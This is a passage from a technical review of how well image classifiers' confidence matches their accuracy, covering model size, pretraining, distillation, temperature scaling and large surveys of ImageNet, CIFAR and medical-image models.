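A likely reason is that larger models lose less accuracy on unfamiliar images, so their confidence doesn't have to fall as far to match their accuracy. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, tested two sizes of ViT and got results consistent with this. The smaller model's accuracy was 35 percentage points lower on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and its ECE on ImageNet-R was 5.2%. The larger model's accuracy was 23 points lower, and its ECE was 3.1%.

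Under shift, calibration improves with model size by much more than it worsens in-distribution, and the improvement is also the more dependable trend. Pinto and colleagues also tested the three largest ConvNeXt sizes, with the same pretraining dataset, and got in-distribution ECEs of 2.9%, 2.3% and 2.4%, whereas the corresponding values in the table above rise from 2.5% to 3.1%. A trend this small can evidently change direction with details of the evaluation.

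Even under shift, larger models are not always better calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ECE tended to rise with size among models trained from scratch on smaller datasets. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found that zero-shot CLIP models became worse calibrated as their image networks grew, while larger models of other kinds tended to be better calibrated under shift. The CLIP models in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* fit this pattern. From the Large to the Huge size, ECE on ImageNet-R rose from 0.080 to 0.090 for ConvNeXt and from 0.094 to 0.098 for ViT, with both sizes trained on the same 2 billion captioned images.

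Minderer and colleagues also found that the architectures with the best in-distribution calibration were the best calibrated under distribution shift. This is compatible with the failures under shift that Ovadia and colleagues reported, because Ovadia's team compared ways of training or correcting the same kind of network, while the 2021 study compared different kinds.

### Does more pretraining improve calibration?

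ViT and MLP-Mixer had learned from very large datasets, which might have explained their good calibration. To test this, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on three datasets. The largest has about 230 times as many images as the smallest, which the paper rounds up to a 300-fold difference. These are the ECEs on ImageNet after temperature scaling:

| Pretraining images | BiT-R50x1 | BiT-R101x3 |
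|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million (ImageNet-21k) | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million (JFT-300) | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

More pretraining data consistently improved accuracy, especially for larger models, but it had no consistent effect on calibration. With every dataset, BiT remained better calibrated than SimCLR at a given accuracy and worse calibrated than ViT and MLP-Mixer.

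These BiT models also differed in pretraining length, so Minderer and colleagues trained more models to separate its effect from that of the number of images. The number of images had no significant effect on calibration when the number of training steps was fixed. Longer training on the same images made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. Like an increase in model size, this moved them along BiT's Pareto set and so did not bring them closer to ViT.

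The near-identical values for BiT-R50x1 are weaker evidence than they look. With the test's 40,000 images and 100 bins, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly calibrated model with 80% accuracy an expected ECE of up to about 0.016. Noise could therefore account for much of the 0.0185, and a modest improvement in true calibration might hardly have changed the measured ECE. The higher ECE of BiT-R101x3 is harder to attribute to noise, which is usually smaller for more accurate models.

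Carrell and colleagues' account, in which more training data improves calibration, concerns the data on which a network minimises its final loss, so this result may not contradict it. All the BiT models finished training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet images, and this last stage may have determined how overconfident they became.

The BiT comparison also used in-distribution images, where pretraining may matter least. Pinto and colleagues compared three newer models with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k. One of them was Swin, a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image. The figures are ECE without temperature scaling:

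| Model | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained | ImageNet-R, pretrained | ImageNet-R, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, Base | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.2% |
| ConvNeXt, Large | 2.3% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Swin, Base | 8.5% | 5.1% | 2.1% | 8.7% |

Pretraining had a mixed effect on ECE for ordinary ImageNet images but greatly reduced it on ImageNet-R for all three models. Roschewitz and colleagues also found an advantage for pretrained models under shift.

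### Accuracy against calibration in selective prediction

Within a model family, the larger of two models is often more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. To judge whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, Minderer and colleagues considered selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and otherwise defers, for example to a doctor. Wrong answers and deferrals both carry a penalty, and poor calibration raises the total by making the model defer too seldom or too often. They concluded that the larger models' better accuracy outweighed their worse calibration.

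A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and a deferral incurs a loss of c. The best policy is to answer whenever the chance of being wrong is below c. A model that is overconfident by a small amount δ also answers inputs where this chance is between c and c + δ. Each of these answers adds at most δ to the expected loss compared with deferring, and the share of inputs affected is roughly proportional to δ. The total loss from miscalibration therefore grows with δ², which is tiny when δ is 0.01 or 0.02, whereas each wrong answer incurs the full loss of 1.

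Suppose a smaller model is perfectly calibrated, and its chance of being correct is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so that its accuracy is 75%. A larger model's chance of being correct is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, for an accuracy of 80%, but its confidence is 0.03 too high, up to the limit of 1. For 1,000 inputs, the total costs are:

| Cost of a deferral | Smaller model | Larger model |
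|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 210.0 | 188.6 |
| 0.10 | 90.0 | 88.6 |
| 0.05 | 47.5 | 48.0 |

The smaller model has a lower overall penalty only in the last row, where the penalty for deferring is so small that the model defers 90% of the inputs. If the larger model were overconfident by 0.01, which is closer to the difference in ECE between the two BiT sizes, it would have the lower overall penalty in all three rows.

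Under distribution shift, choosing between models is usually easier because the larger model tends to be both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues add that some recent model families lost calibration so slowly under shift that their loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. Calibration still matters to anyone who needs the probability itself, for instance to combine it with other evidence about a patient.

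### Is architecture the cause?

The paper's abstract calls architecture "a major determinant of calibration properties". The evidence is that model families differ in calibration at equal accuracy, and neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explains the difference. The two best-calibrated families, ViT and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions.

But the families differ in more than these three respects. The original papers describe different training recipes, so Minderer and colleagues did not vary architecture alone. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced ViT, used the Adam optimiser for pretraining, even for its comparison ResNets, and noted that ResNets are normally trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. Those ResNets were trained for 7 passes over the 300 million images, compared with 30 in BiT's recipe. Compared with stochastic gradient descent, Adam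 lowered a 50-layer ResNet's ImageNet accuracy from 78.2% to 77.5% but raised a larger ResNet's from 84.4% to 85.0%, so the choice of optimiser can affect two networks differently. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) sometimes adds mixup during fine-tuning, and mixup can change calibration considerably.

The 2021 results contain evidence that training affects calibration. BiT and SimCLR are both ResNets, but SimCLR was worse calibrated at the same accuracy, regardless of which dataset BiT was pretrained on. They differ mainly in whether pretraining used labels, which only BiT's did. Because the pretraining experiments used only BiT, they can't rule out that ViT's calibration is partly due to its pretraining data.

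The difference between convolutional and other networks is also less clear in later architectures. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner when they compared two convolutional families, BiT and ConvNeXt, with two transformer families, ViT and Swin. On ImageNet, ViT had the lowest ECE, at 1.4 to 1.8%, followed by ConvNeXt at 2.3 to 2.9%, while Swin, also a transformer, had 5.5 to 8.4%. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* attributes its disagreement with the 2021 study to that study's older convolutional networks. Neither comparison used temperature scaling, so neither directly tests the differences that Minderer and colleagues found after applying it. Hekler and colleagues later challenged the 2021 conclusions with a newer generation of pretrained models.

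Pinto and colleagues also found that image preparation could change BiT's results as much as a change of architecture. In their main tests, they resized and cropped the images the same way for every model. When they instead used the preparation recommended for each model, the ECE of BiT-R50x1 on ImageNet fell from 3.5% to 1.6%, and that of BiT-R101x1 fell from 5.1% to 1.2%. On ImageNet-A, the ECE of BiT-R50x1 fell from 43% to 20%. Results for the other three families hardly changed. With either preparation, comparisons on ImageNet-A are unfair to BiT because the dataset consists of images that a ResNet misclassified.

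CLIP provides a more direct test, because researchers have trained it with several image architectures and datasets. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 32 fine-tuned ones with 127 other ImageNet classifiers. The zero-shot models included ResNets, ConvNeXts and vision transformers. Before temperature scaling, their calibration depended heavily on the training data. Models trained on WIT, the dataset behind OpenAI's original CLIP models, clustered separately from those trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. Models trained on only 80 million LAION images were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Minderer and colleagues' favourable result for CLIP came mainly from models trained on WIT, so it doesn't hold for CLIP in general.

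CLIP users often average across 80 phrasings of each class description. Tu and colleagues found that using a single phrasing lowered accuracy but also lowered calibration error.

After temperature scaling, the zero-shot CLIP models followed their own consistent trend and were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy, both in-distribution and under shift. They include both convolutional networks and transformers, so their advantage is more likely to come from the training method or the use of text than from the architecture of the image network. Fine-tuning on ImageNet provides further evidence, because it removed this advantage without changing the image architecture. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set.

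## Surveys of 523 public models and 117,702 trained networks, 2022 to 2024

The 2021 comparison left unclear how much architecture itself determines calibration, because model families also differ in how they were trained. Two later studies examined many more networks. Galil and colleagues tested 523 ImageNet classifiers trained and published by other groups, and Tao and colleagues tested every network in a systematic catalogue of small designs.

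Galil and colleagues took their models from timm and Torchvision, two public software libraries. They measured ECE (with 15 equal-width bins), AUROC and coverage. Coverage is the share of images that a model can classify at a required accuracy if it classifies only those on which it is most confident.

### Calibrated confidence that cannot rank answers

To explain why they needed more than ECE, Galil and colleagues imagine two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same:

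| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Confidence | Always 0.95 | 0.6 when right, 0.4 when wrong |
| ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| NLL | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.54 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage at an accuracy above 95% | 0 | 40% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B's confidence is 0.4 too low on every right answer and 0.4 too high on every wrong one, so its ECE is 0.4. Yet an investor who trades only when model B's confidence is 0.6 never loses money on a wrong prediction. An investor using model A takes a 5% risk on every trade and can't tell from its confidence which trades to avoid.

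Model B's calibration is also easy to repair. Anyone with enough labelled predictions could replace 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which would bring ECE to zero without changing the ranking. (Temperature scaling couldn't do this, because the most probable of three classes always has a probability of at least one third.) No such replacement can improve model A's ranking, since all its answers have the same confidence. Calibration matters more when the user can't skip any cases. Galil and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster who must issue a probability every day, for whom ECE or the Brier score is more useful than AUROC.

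Real models differ in the same way. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, is more accurate overall than a ViT trained with the SAM optimiser. But the ViT exceeds 95% accuracy on the half of the images where it is most confident, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never exceeds 95%, however few of its most confident images are counted. The best ViT reached 99% accuracy on 47% of the images. Across all 523 models, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 and had almost no correlation with accuracy. Models with a higher AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, but the rank correlation was only −0.44, so a model chosen for one measure can do poorly on the other.

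The smallest ViT, ViT-T/16, had an ECE of 0.0054. On a test set of this size, a perfectly calibrated model with 75% accuracy would have an expected ECE of up to about 0.006 by chance, so differences between the models with the lowest ECE mean little.

### How temperature scaling changes the ranking

Temperature scaling never changes which class a model chooses for an image, but it can change which of two images gets the higher confidence. Suppose the chosen class has one serious rival on one image and five weaker rivals on another:

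| Rivals of the chosen class | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One class, 1 logit behind | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Five classes, each 2 logits behind | 0.596 | 0.916 |

At the lower temperature, the distance to the nearest rival matters more and the number of rivals matters less, so the order of the two images reverses. This can't happen with only two classes.

Galil and colleagues fitted temperatures on 5,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 45,000. Temperature scaling improved AUROC for most models. The models that improved usually had a fitted temperature below 1, while AUROC tended to fall for models with a temperature above 1. Scaling even raised the ECE of some models, which is possible because fitting minimises NLL instead of ECE.

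### Distillation in matched pairs

In distillation, a student network learns to match the class probabilities of a teacher network, often while also learning from the true labels. Galil and colleagues compared models trained with and without distillation, using pairs that were otherwise alike. They did the same for three other methods:

- adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network
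- pretraining on ImageNet-21k
- weakly or semi-supervised learning, which uses images with unreliable labels or none

Distillation improved ECE and AUROC more than any of the other training regimes compared. Pretraining improved ECE only slightly and tended to lower AUROC. Distillation helped even when the teacher was much worse than the student on both measures. Some students were pruned copies of their teachers, with parts removed, and these also improved on their teachers, though generally on only one of the two measures. Pruning without distillation brought no improvement.

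The results for the other methods are less settled. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) makes similar comparisons among 326 public ImageNet models. It lists calibration among the qualities that improved most with pretraining on ImageNet-21k, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarial training tended to raise calibration error. The two studies used different pairs of models and different metrics. *Beyond Accuracy* combines ECE with a class-wise error that uses equal-mass bins, the type of metric that disagreed with most others on Tao and colleagues' reduced ImageNet.

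### What a student inherits from its teacher

Galil and colleagues could not explain why distillation helps so much. One plausible reason is that the teacher's probabilities act as soft labels, much like label smoothing, and keep the student from becoming too confident. If so, an overconfident teacher would help less, because its probabilities are almost the same as ordinary labels.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, express this as a formula. They treat an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities, with weight 1 − k, and the true label, with weight k. If the student's loss gives weight λ to the teacher and 1 − λ to the true label, the total weight on the true label is

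1 − λ + λk

Kim and colleagues used λ = 0.9 on CIFAR-100. With a calibrated teacher, k is 0 and the true label has a weight of 0.1. When k is 0.5, that weight rises to 0.55, so the student learns mostly from the true labels, which push its confidence towards 1.

They trained two student networks with each of 17 teachers. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variance in the students' accuracy, compared with 68% and 56% for the teacher's own accuracy. *Revisit the Essence of Distilling Knowledge Through Calibration* had already reported a correlation between a teacher's calibration and the success of distillation. Correlations like these could arise because the teachers also differ in other ways. Kim and colleagues therefore softened the same teacher with a temperature of 1.5, which left its accuracy unchanged:

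| Teacher and student | Teacher's temperature | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ShuffleNet | 1 | 9.3% | 16.9% | 72.69% |
| ResNet, ShuffleNet | 1.5 | 2.9% | 8.7% | 73.66% |
| Two wide ResNets | 1 | 11.2% | 11.1% | 75.33% |
| Two wide ResNets | 1.5 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 75.85% |

The softer teacher produced a better-calibrated and slightly more accurate student in both cases. This is compatible with Galil and colleagues' finding that poorly calibrated teachers can help, since a student may do better with a poorly calibrated teacher than with none, and better still with a well-calibrated one.

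A student can be miscalibrated even if its teacher is perfectly calibrated. If the teacher is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.9, and a weaker student copies that confidence but is right only 80% of the time, the student is overconfident by 0.1. According to *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), the standard distillation loss transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. The student's training can also correct some of the teacher's errors. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), students trained on blended images, as in mixup, were less overconfident than their ResNet teacher.

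Language models can also pass on overconfidence to models distilled from them. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a teacher with 74.5% mean confidence and 44.7% accuracy on algebra questions, and a student with 48% mean confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Another student learned from a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activity. The probe's mean confidence was within 2 percentage points of its accuracy, and its student's was within about 6 points. Comparing averages in this way can hide errors that cancel out.

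Teacher size may also matter. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), student language models were mostly overconfident when judged against their teacher's top choice, but those with the largest teachers were underconfident where the teacher was most confident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration as largely untested for language models that act as agents over many steps.

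### Larger models improve in some families and worsen in others

Across all 523 models, Galil and colleagues found almost no correlation between ECE and either accuracy or the number of parameters. Within individual families, the correlations were often strong but went in opposite directions. The table gives rank correlations with the number of parameters, where +1 would mean that every larger model is better than every smaller one:

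| Family | Type | Models | Size and calibration | Size and ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | Transformer | 28 | +0.94 | −0.79 |
| NFNet | Convolutional | 13 | +0.81 | +0.63 |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 33 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Convolutional | 15 | −0.47 | −0.63 |
| ViT | Transformer | 31 | −0.67 | +0.50 |
| BiT | Convolutional | 8 | −0.85 | −0.20 |
| DLA | Convolutional | 10 | −0.90 | +0.77 |

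XCiT is a transformer whose attention works across feature channels instead of image patches, and DLA is a convolutional network that merges features from many depths. Larger DLA models have worse calibration but better ranking, while larger XCiT models have better calibration but worse ranking. Distillation reduced XCiT's correlation between size and calibration from 0.94 to 0.02, so these trends aren't fixed properties of an architecture. The negative correlation for BiT agrees with the slight rise in ECE with size that Minderer and colleagues found on in-distribution images.

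The change of sign could come partly from ECE itself, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Suppose confidence rises by 3 percentage points more than accuracy as the models in a family grow. If the small models are overconfident by 2 points, the large ones are overconfident by 5 and have a higher ECE. If the small models are underconfident by 5 points, the large ones are underconfident by only 2 and have a lower ECE. Some of the 523 models needed a temperature below 1, which usually indicates underconfidence. Testing this explanation would require the average confidence and accuracy of every model in a family.

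Rank correlations also don't show how much ECE changes. A family whose ECE rises from 0.020 to 0.022 can have the same correlation as one whose ECE rises to 0.10. Many families in the full list have only four to six models, and with four models a perfect positive or negative correlation arises by chance one time in twelve. Chance is much less likely to explain the strong correlation among the 28 XCiT models.

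### Why only some vision transformers did well

The best models on every measure were ViTs trained with certain recipes. An earlier version of the study, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), covered 484 models and credited the ViT architecture itself. When Galil and colleagues expanded the sample to 523 models, they found that other ViTs, some nearly identical in design, did much worse, so the earlier conclusion had depended on which models were sampled.

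Galil and colleagues then looked for what the successful training recipes had in common. Pretraining was not enough to explain the difference. In eight pairs of models that differed only in pretraining on ImageNet-21k, it raised AUROC by just 0.16 on a scale of 100, and ViTs trained with SAM ranked their answers very well without any pretraining. The choice of optimiser did not separate good recipes from bad ones either. The researchers also thought advanced augmentation was an unlikely explanation, since some of the best recipes didn't use it. The only remaining candidate was batch size, the number of images the network processes before each update. It was 4,096 in the successful recipes and at most 2,048 in the others, but they considered this difference too small to explain the results.

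However, dropout and CutMix could also explain the results of their comparison of seven recipes. The three successful recipes all used dropout without CutMix, while the four unsuccessful ones all used CutMix without dropout. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. Good recipes can do without augmentation, but CutMix may still harm calibration. Its mixed labels resemble those of mixup, which made some networks underconfident in earlier experiments. The seven recipes differ in too many ways to show whether dropout or CutMix made the difference, but a controlled test of CutMix would be easy to run.

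### The catalogue of 39,234 architectures

Tao and colleagues avoided the problem of an arbitrary sample by testing every network in *NATS-Bench*, a catalogue that Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) built to compare algorithms that search for good network designs. Dong, Liu and colleagues had already trained the networks, so Tao and colleagues only had to measure calibration.

Each network repeats a small block called a cell. In one part of the catalogue, the topology space, the cell varies. It has four nodes, with a connection between every pair, which makes six connections. Each connection carries one of five operations:

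- a 1 × 1 convolution
- a 3 × 3 convolution
- average pooling
- a skip connection, which passes values on unchanged
- no connection at all

This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Only 6,466 are distinct, because different choices of skipped and missing connections can produce the same network.

The size space keeps the cell fixed and varies the number of filters in five layers. Each layer has one of eight widths from 8 to 64, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Dong and colleagues trained every network on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and images of only 16 × 16 pixels:

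| Part of the catalogue | Architectures | Datasets | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology space | 6,466 | 3 | 19,398 |
| Size space | 32,768 | 3 | 98,304 |
| Total | 39,234 | 3 | 117,702 |

Tao and colleagues write of 117,702 unique architectures, but this number counts each architecture three times, once for each dataset.

### Calibration on one dataset says little about another

If some architectures were inherently well calibrated, they would rank well on all three datasets. Tao and colleagues tested this in the topology space with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs ranked in the same order on both datasets minus the share ranked in the opposite order. ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with ECE on CIFAR-100 and none with ECE on the reduced ImageNet. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet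 was negative. The correlation was somewhat higher between CIFAR-100 and the reduced ImageNet, which both have many classes.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned eleven vision transformers on the same datasets and got similar results. Someone who needs a calibrated classifier for medical scans therefore can't rely on a ranking measured on photographs.

Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but this pattern did not hold across the whole topology space. Part of the reason may be that average overconfidence can't exceed the error rate, which is 6% at 94% accuracy. Accurate networks in the catalogue often came fairly close to this limit, with an ECE of about 4%. The limit is higher for less accurate networks, and some of those may never have fitted their training images well enough to become overconfident.

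Tao and colleagues also found almost no correlation between ECE before and after temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. They conclude that a network that starts out well calibrated won't necessarily be among the best after correction, as Wang, Feng and Zhang had argued for regularised networks. Noise probably contributes. On the 8,000 images left for testing, even a perfectly calibrated network with 93% accuracy would have an expected ECE of up to about 0.009 using 15 bins, so the ranking of well-corrected networks could be largely random. In Galil and colleagues' survey, the ranking of model families stayed similar after scaling. That survey had more than five times as many test images and compared families whose calibration differed more.

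To find architectures that are both accurate and calibrated, Tao and colleagues ran search algorithms on a score that combines accuracy with 1 − ECE. When the score gave extra weight to calibration, one algorithm found a network with 93.62% accuracy and an ECE of 3.90%. When it searched for accuracy alone, it found one with 93.91% accuracy and an ECE of 4.20%. Temperature scaling or a better-calibrated teacher often lowers ECE by much more than this difference of 0.3 percentage points.

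### Size and survivorship bias

In the size space, ECE on CIFAR-10 rose over the first few size groups and then fell as networks grew further, but on the reduced ImageNet it kept rising. Widening all five layers from 8 to 64 filters raised ECE there from about 3% to 8%, but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

Tao and colleagues suggest that survivorship bias may partly explain the belief that larger networks are worse calibrated, because researchers tend to study only architectures that perform well. In the topology space, which also includes those that perform poorly, ECE varied widely among cells with few parameters and less among cells with more parameters, which were not necessarily worse calibrated. A survey of only the successful small cells could therefore make small networks look better calibrated than they usually are.

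This is a reasonable objection to trends across published models, but it doesn't apply to the 2017 sweeps, in which Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of one design. The rise from 3% to 8% on the reduced ImageNet agrees with those sweeps. The size space also reflects selection, because all 32,768 of its architectures use the cell that performed best on CIFAR-100.

### Networks from 22,000 to 19.8 million parameters

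A smaller experiment from 2026 also found that ECE can rise and then fall with size. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100, each from five random starting points. Eight were plain convolutional networks that they call ScaleCNN, and ten were versions of MobileNetV2, a design for phones. A selection shows the trends:

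| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN | 22,000 | 41.7% | 0.013 |
| ScaleCNN | 307,000 | 66.5% | 0.073 |
| ScaleCNN | 1.2 million | 71.8% | 0.110 |
| ScaleCNN | 2.7 million | 73.8% | 0.102 |
| ScaleCNN | 4.7 million | 75.3% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 51.9% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67.0% | 0.053 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70.0% | 0.059 |
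| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70.2% | 0.072 |

The smallest network appears to be well calibrated, although it is a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 41.7%. Its ECE of 0.013 is about what a perfectly calibrated network of that accuracy would get by chance on 10,000 test images. Alnemari and colleagues caution that the low ECE mainly reflects a match between the network's accuracy and its mean confidence of 0.425, but this seems too cautious. Matching averages alone don't produce a low ECE, because gaps in different bins don't cancel, and the network's confidence did vary, averaging 0.57 on correct answers and 0.32 on wrong ones.

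Carrell and colleagues attribute miscalibration to the gap between training and test performance. This explanation fits the rising part of the curve, because larger networks can memorise more of the 50,000 training images. The largest ScaleCNN had a training loss of 0.028 but misclassified 24.7% of the test images.

The later fall could occur because larger networks keep making fewer test errors after they have memorised the training set, which limits how overconfident they can be. This would also explain why MobileNetV2's ECE never fell, since its accuracy had almost stopped improving. The reduced ImageNet has three times as many training images, so the small networks in the catalogue may not have been large enough to reach the turning point. Fewer errors can't fully explain the fall, though, because ScaleCNN's ECE also shrank relative to its test error, from 39% of that error at 1.2 million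 parameters to 33% at 4.7 million.

### Uploaded models and exhaustive catalogues

The 523 public models include ones that people use, but they aren't all independent evidence. Fifty are EfficientNets, for example, and models from one research group often share a training recipe. The effect of a few recipes can therefore be mistaken for a property of an architecture, as happened with the conclusion about ViTs that was later revised. Matched pairs reduce this problem, but they exist only where someone published both versions, and Hesse and colleagues' different result for pretraining suggests that the choice of pairs and metrics still matters.

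An exhaustive catalogue gives better evidence about the effects of design, partly because it includes the failures, but it covers a narrow range of designs. About 84% of the architectures differ only in the width of their layers, and all are small convolutional networks. A training recipe may suit some widths better than others, so even the effect of size could change with different training. Calibration ranks hardly carried over between the catalogue's three datasets, so there is little reason to expect them to carry over to large pretrained models. The catalogue is more useful for disproving general rules, such as the claim that larger networks are always worse calibrated, because a single well-controlled exception is enough.

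## Pretrained models that are underconfident, from 2025

There were already hints in Galil and colleagues' survey that some public models were underconfident. In 2025, Hekler and colleagues found that three newer pretrained networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were all underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. As the photographs became more distorted, ECE fell for these networks but rose for three older ones, ResNet, ViT and Swin.

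### Six models on ImageNet

All six models are checkpoints (published sets of trained weights) from the timm library. BEiT and EVA were trained partly by masked image modelling, in which a network predicts hidden parts of an image.

| Model | Generation | Type | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older | Convolutional | None |
| Swin-S3-B | Older | Transformer | None |
| ViT-B/16 | Older | Transformer | ImageNet-21k |
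| ConvNeXt-B | Newer | Convolutional | ImageNet-22k |
| BEiT-B/16 | Newer | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, masked images, then labels |
| EVA-S/14 | Newer | Transformer | ImageNet-22k, masked images |

ImageNet-22k is another name for ImageNet-21k. Hekler and colleagues tested on 90% of the ImageNet validation images and used the other 10% to fit corrections such as temperature scaling. The newer models were more accurate than the older ones but had a higher ECE, as a comparison of ConvNeXt and ViT shows:

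| Model | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 77%. The calibration error is too large to explain by sampling noise, since a perfectly calibrated model with the same accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.005 on this many images. The pattern also held with 25 and 50 bins.

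Hekler and colleagues conclude that there is now a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, contrary to what Minderer and colleagues found in 2021. The disagreement is mostly about ECE before correction. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt was both more accurate and better calibrated than ViT, so most of ConvNeXt's initial error was general underconfidence that rescaling by a single number could remove. Temperature scaling had almost no effect on Swin. Isotonic regression and splines, which are more flexible, reduced ECE further in all six models.

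### Why ECE can fall as images get worse

Hekler and colleagues also tested the models on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five came from ImageNet-C, which has 19 types of corruption at five severities, and the other two were ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. As severity increased on ImageNet-C, ECE rose steadily for the older models and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNetV2, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

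Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. This makes an overconfident model more overconfident, but in an underconfident model it first closes the gap between the two. The following table uses invented numbers for a two-class model that gives every image in a row the same confidence. Its fitted temperature is 0.67, which raises its confidence on clean images from 0.77 to the correct value of 0.86:

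| Images (invented example) | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | ECE, uncorrected | Confidence, corrected | ECE, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Mildly corrupted | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Severely corrupted | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

Without correction, ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.02 because accuracy drops by 24 percentage points and confidence by only 13. The model was underconfident at first, so the larger drop in accuracy brought the two closer together, but its confidence didn't become a better indicator of its errors. If accuracy fell further, ECE would rise again, this time because of overconfidence.

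Temperature scaling removes this margin. This improves calibration on clean and mildly corrupted images, but on severely corrupted ones it raises confidence that was already slightly too high. In this example, scaling makes calibration worse whenever accuracy is below the midpoint between the original and scaled confidences. For the severely corrupted images, accuracy is 0.62 and the midpoint is 0.67.

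EVA follows this pattern. On ImageNet-C, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5. The three other corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened its calibration at both severities. Correction raised EVA's ECE even on ImageNetV2, where the shift is much milder. ConvNeXt still benefited there, but correction raised its ECE on ImageNet-A. This is compatible with ConvNeXt staying underconfident even under severe shift, because a correction can overshoot and leave a model's confidence further from its accuracy than before.

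Overconfident models don't have this problem, because correction lowers their confidence, as it should under shift. Correction improved ResNet and ViT on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, though less on ImageNet-A. Even so, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older ones after correction, including under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues therefore recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling. A user who expects badly degraded images, and can tolerate underconfidence on good ones, might do better to use ConvNeXt without temperature scaling.

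### Convolutional networks did better on medical images

To find out whether these results hold outside ImageNet, Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on four medical datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | 2 |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 10,015 | 7 |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | 4 |

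They replaced each network's last layer, trained only the new layer, and then trained the whole network with smaller updates for the early layers. ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. The division was now between convolutional networks and transformers rather than between older and newer models.

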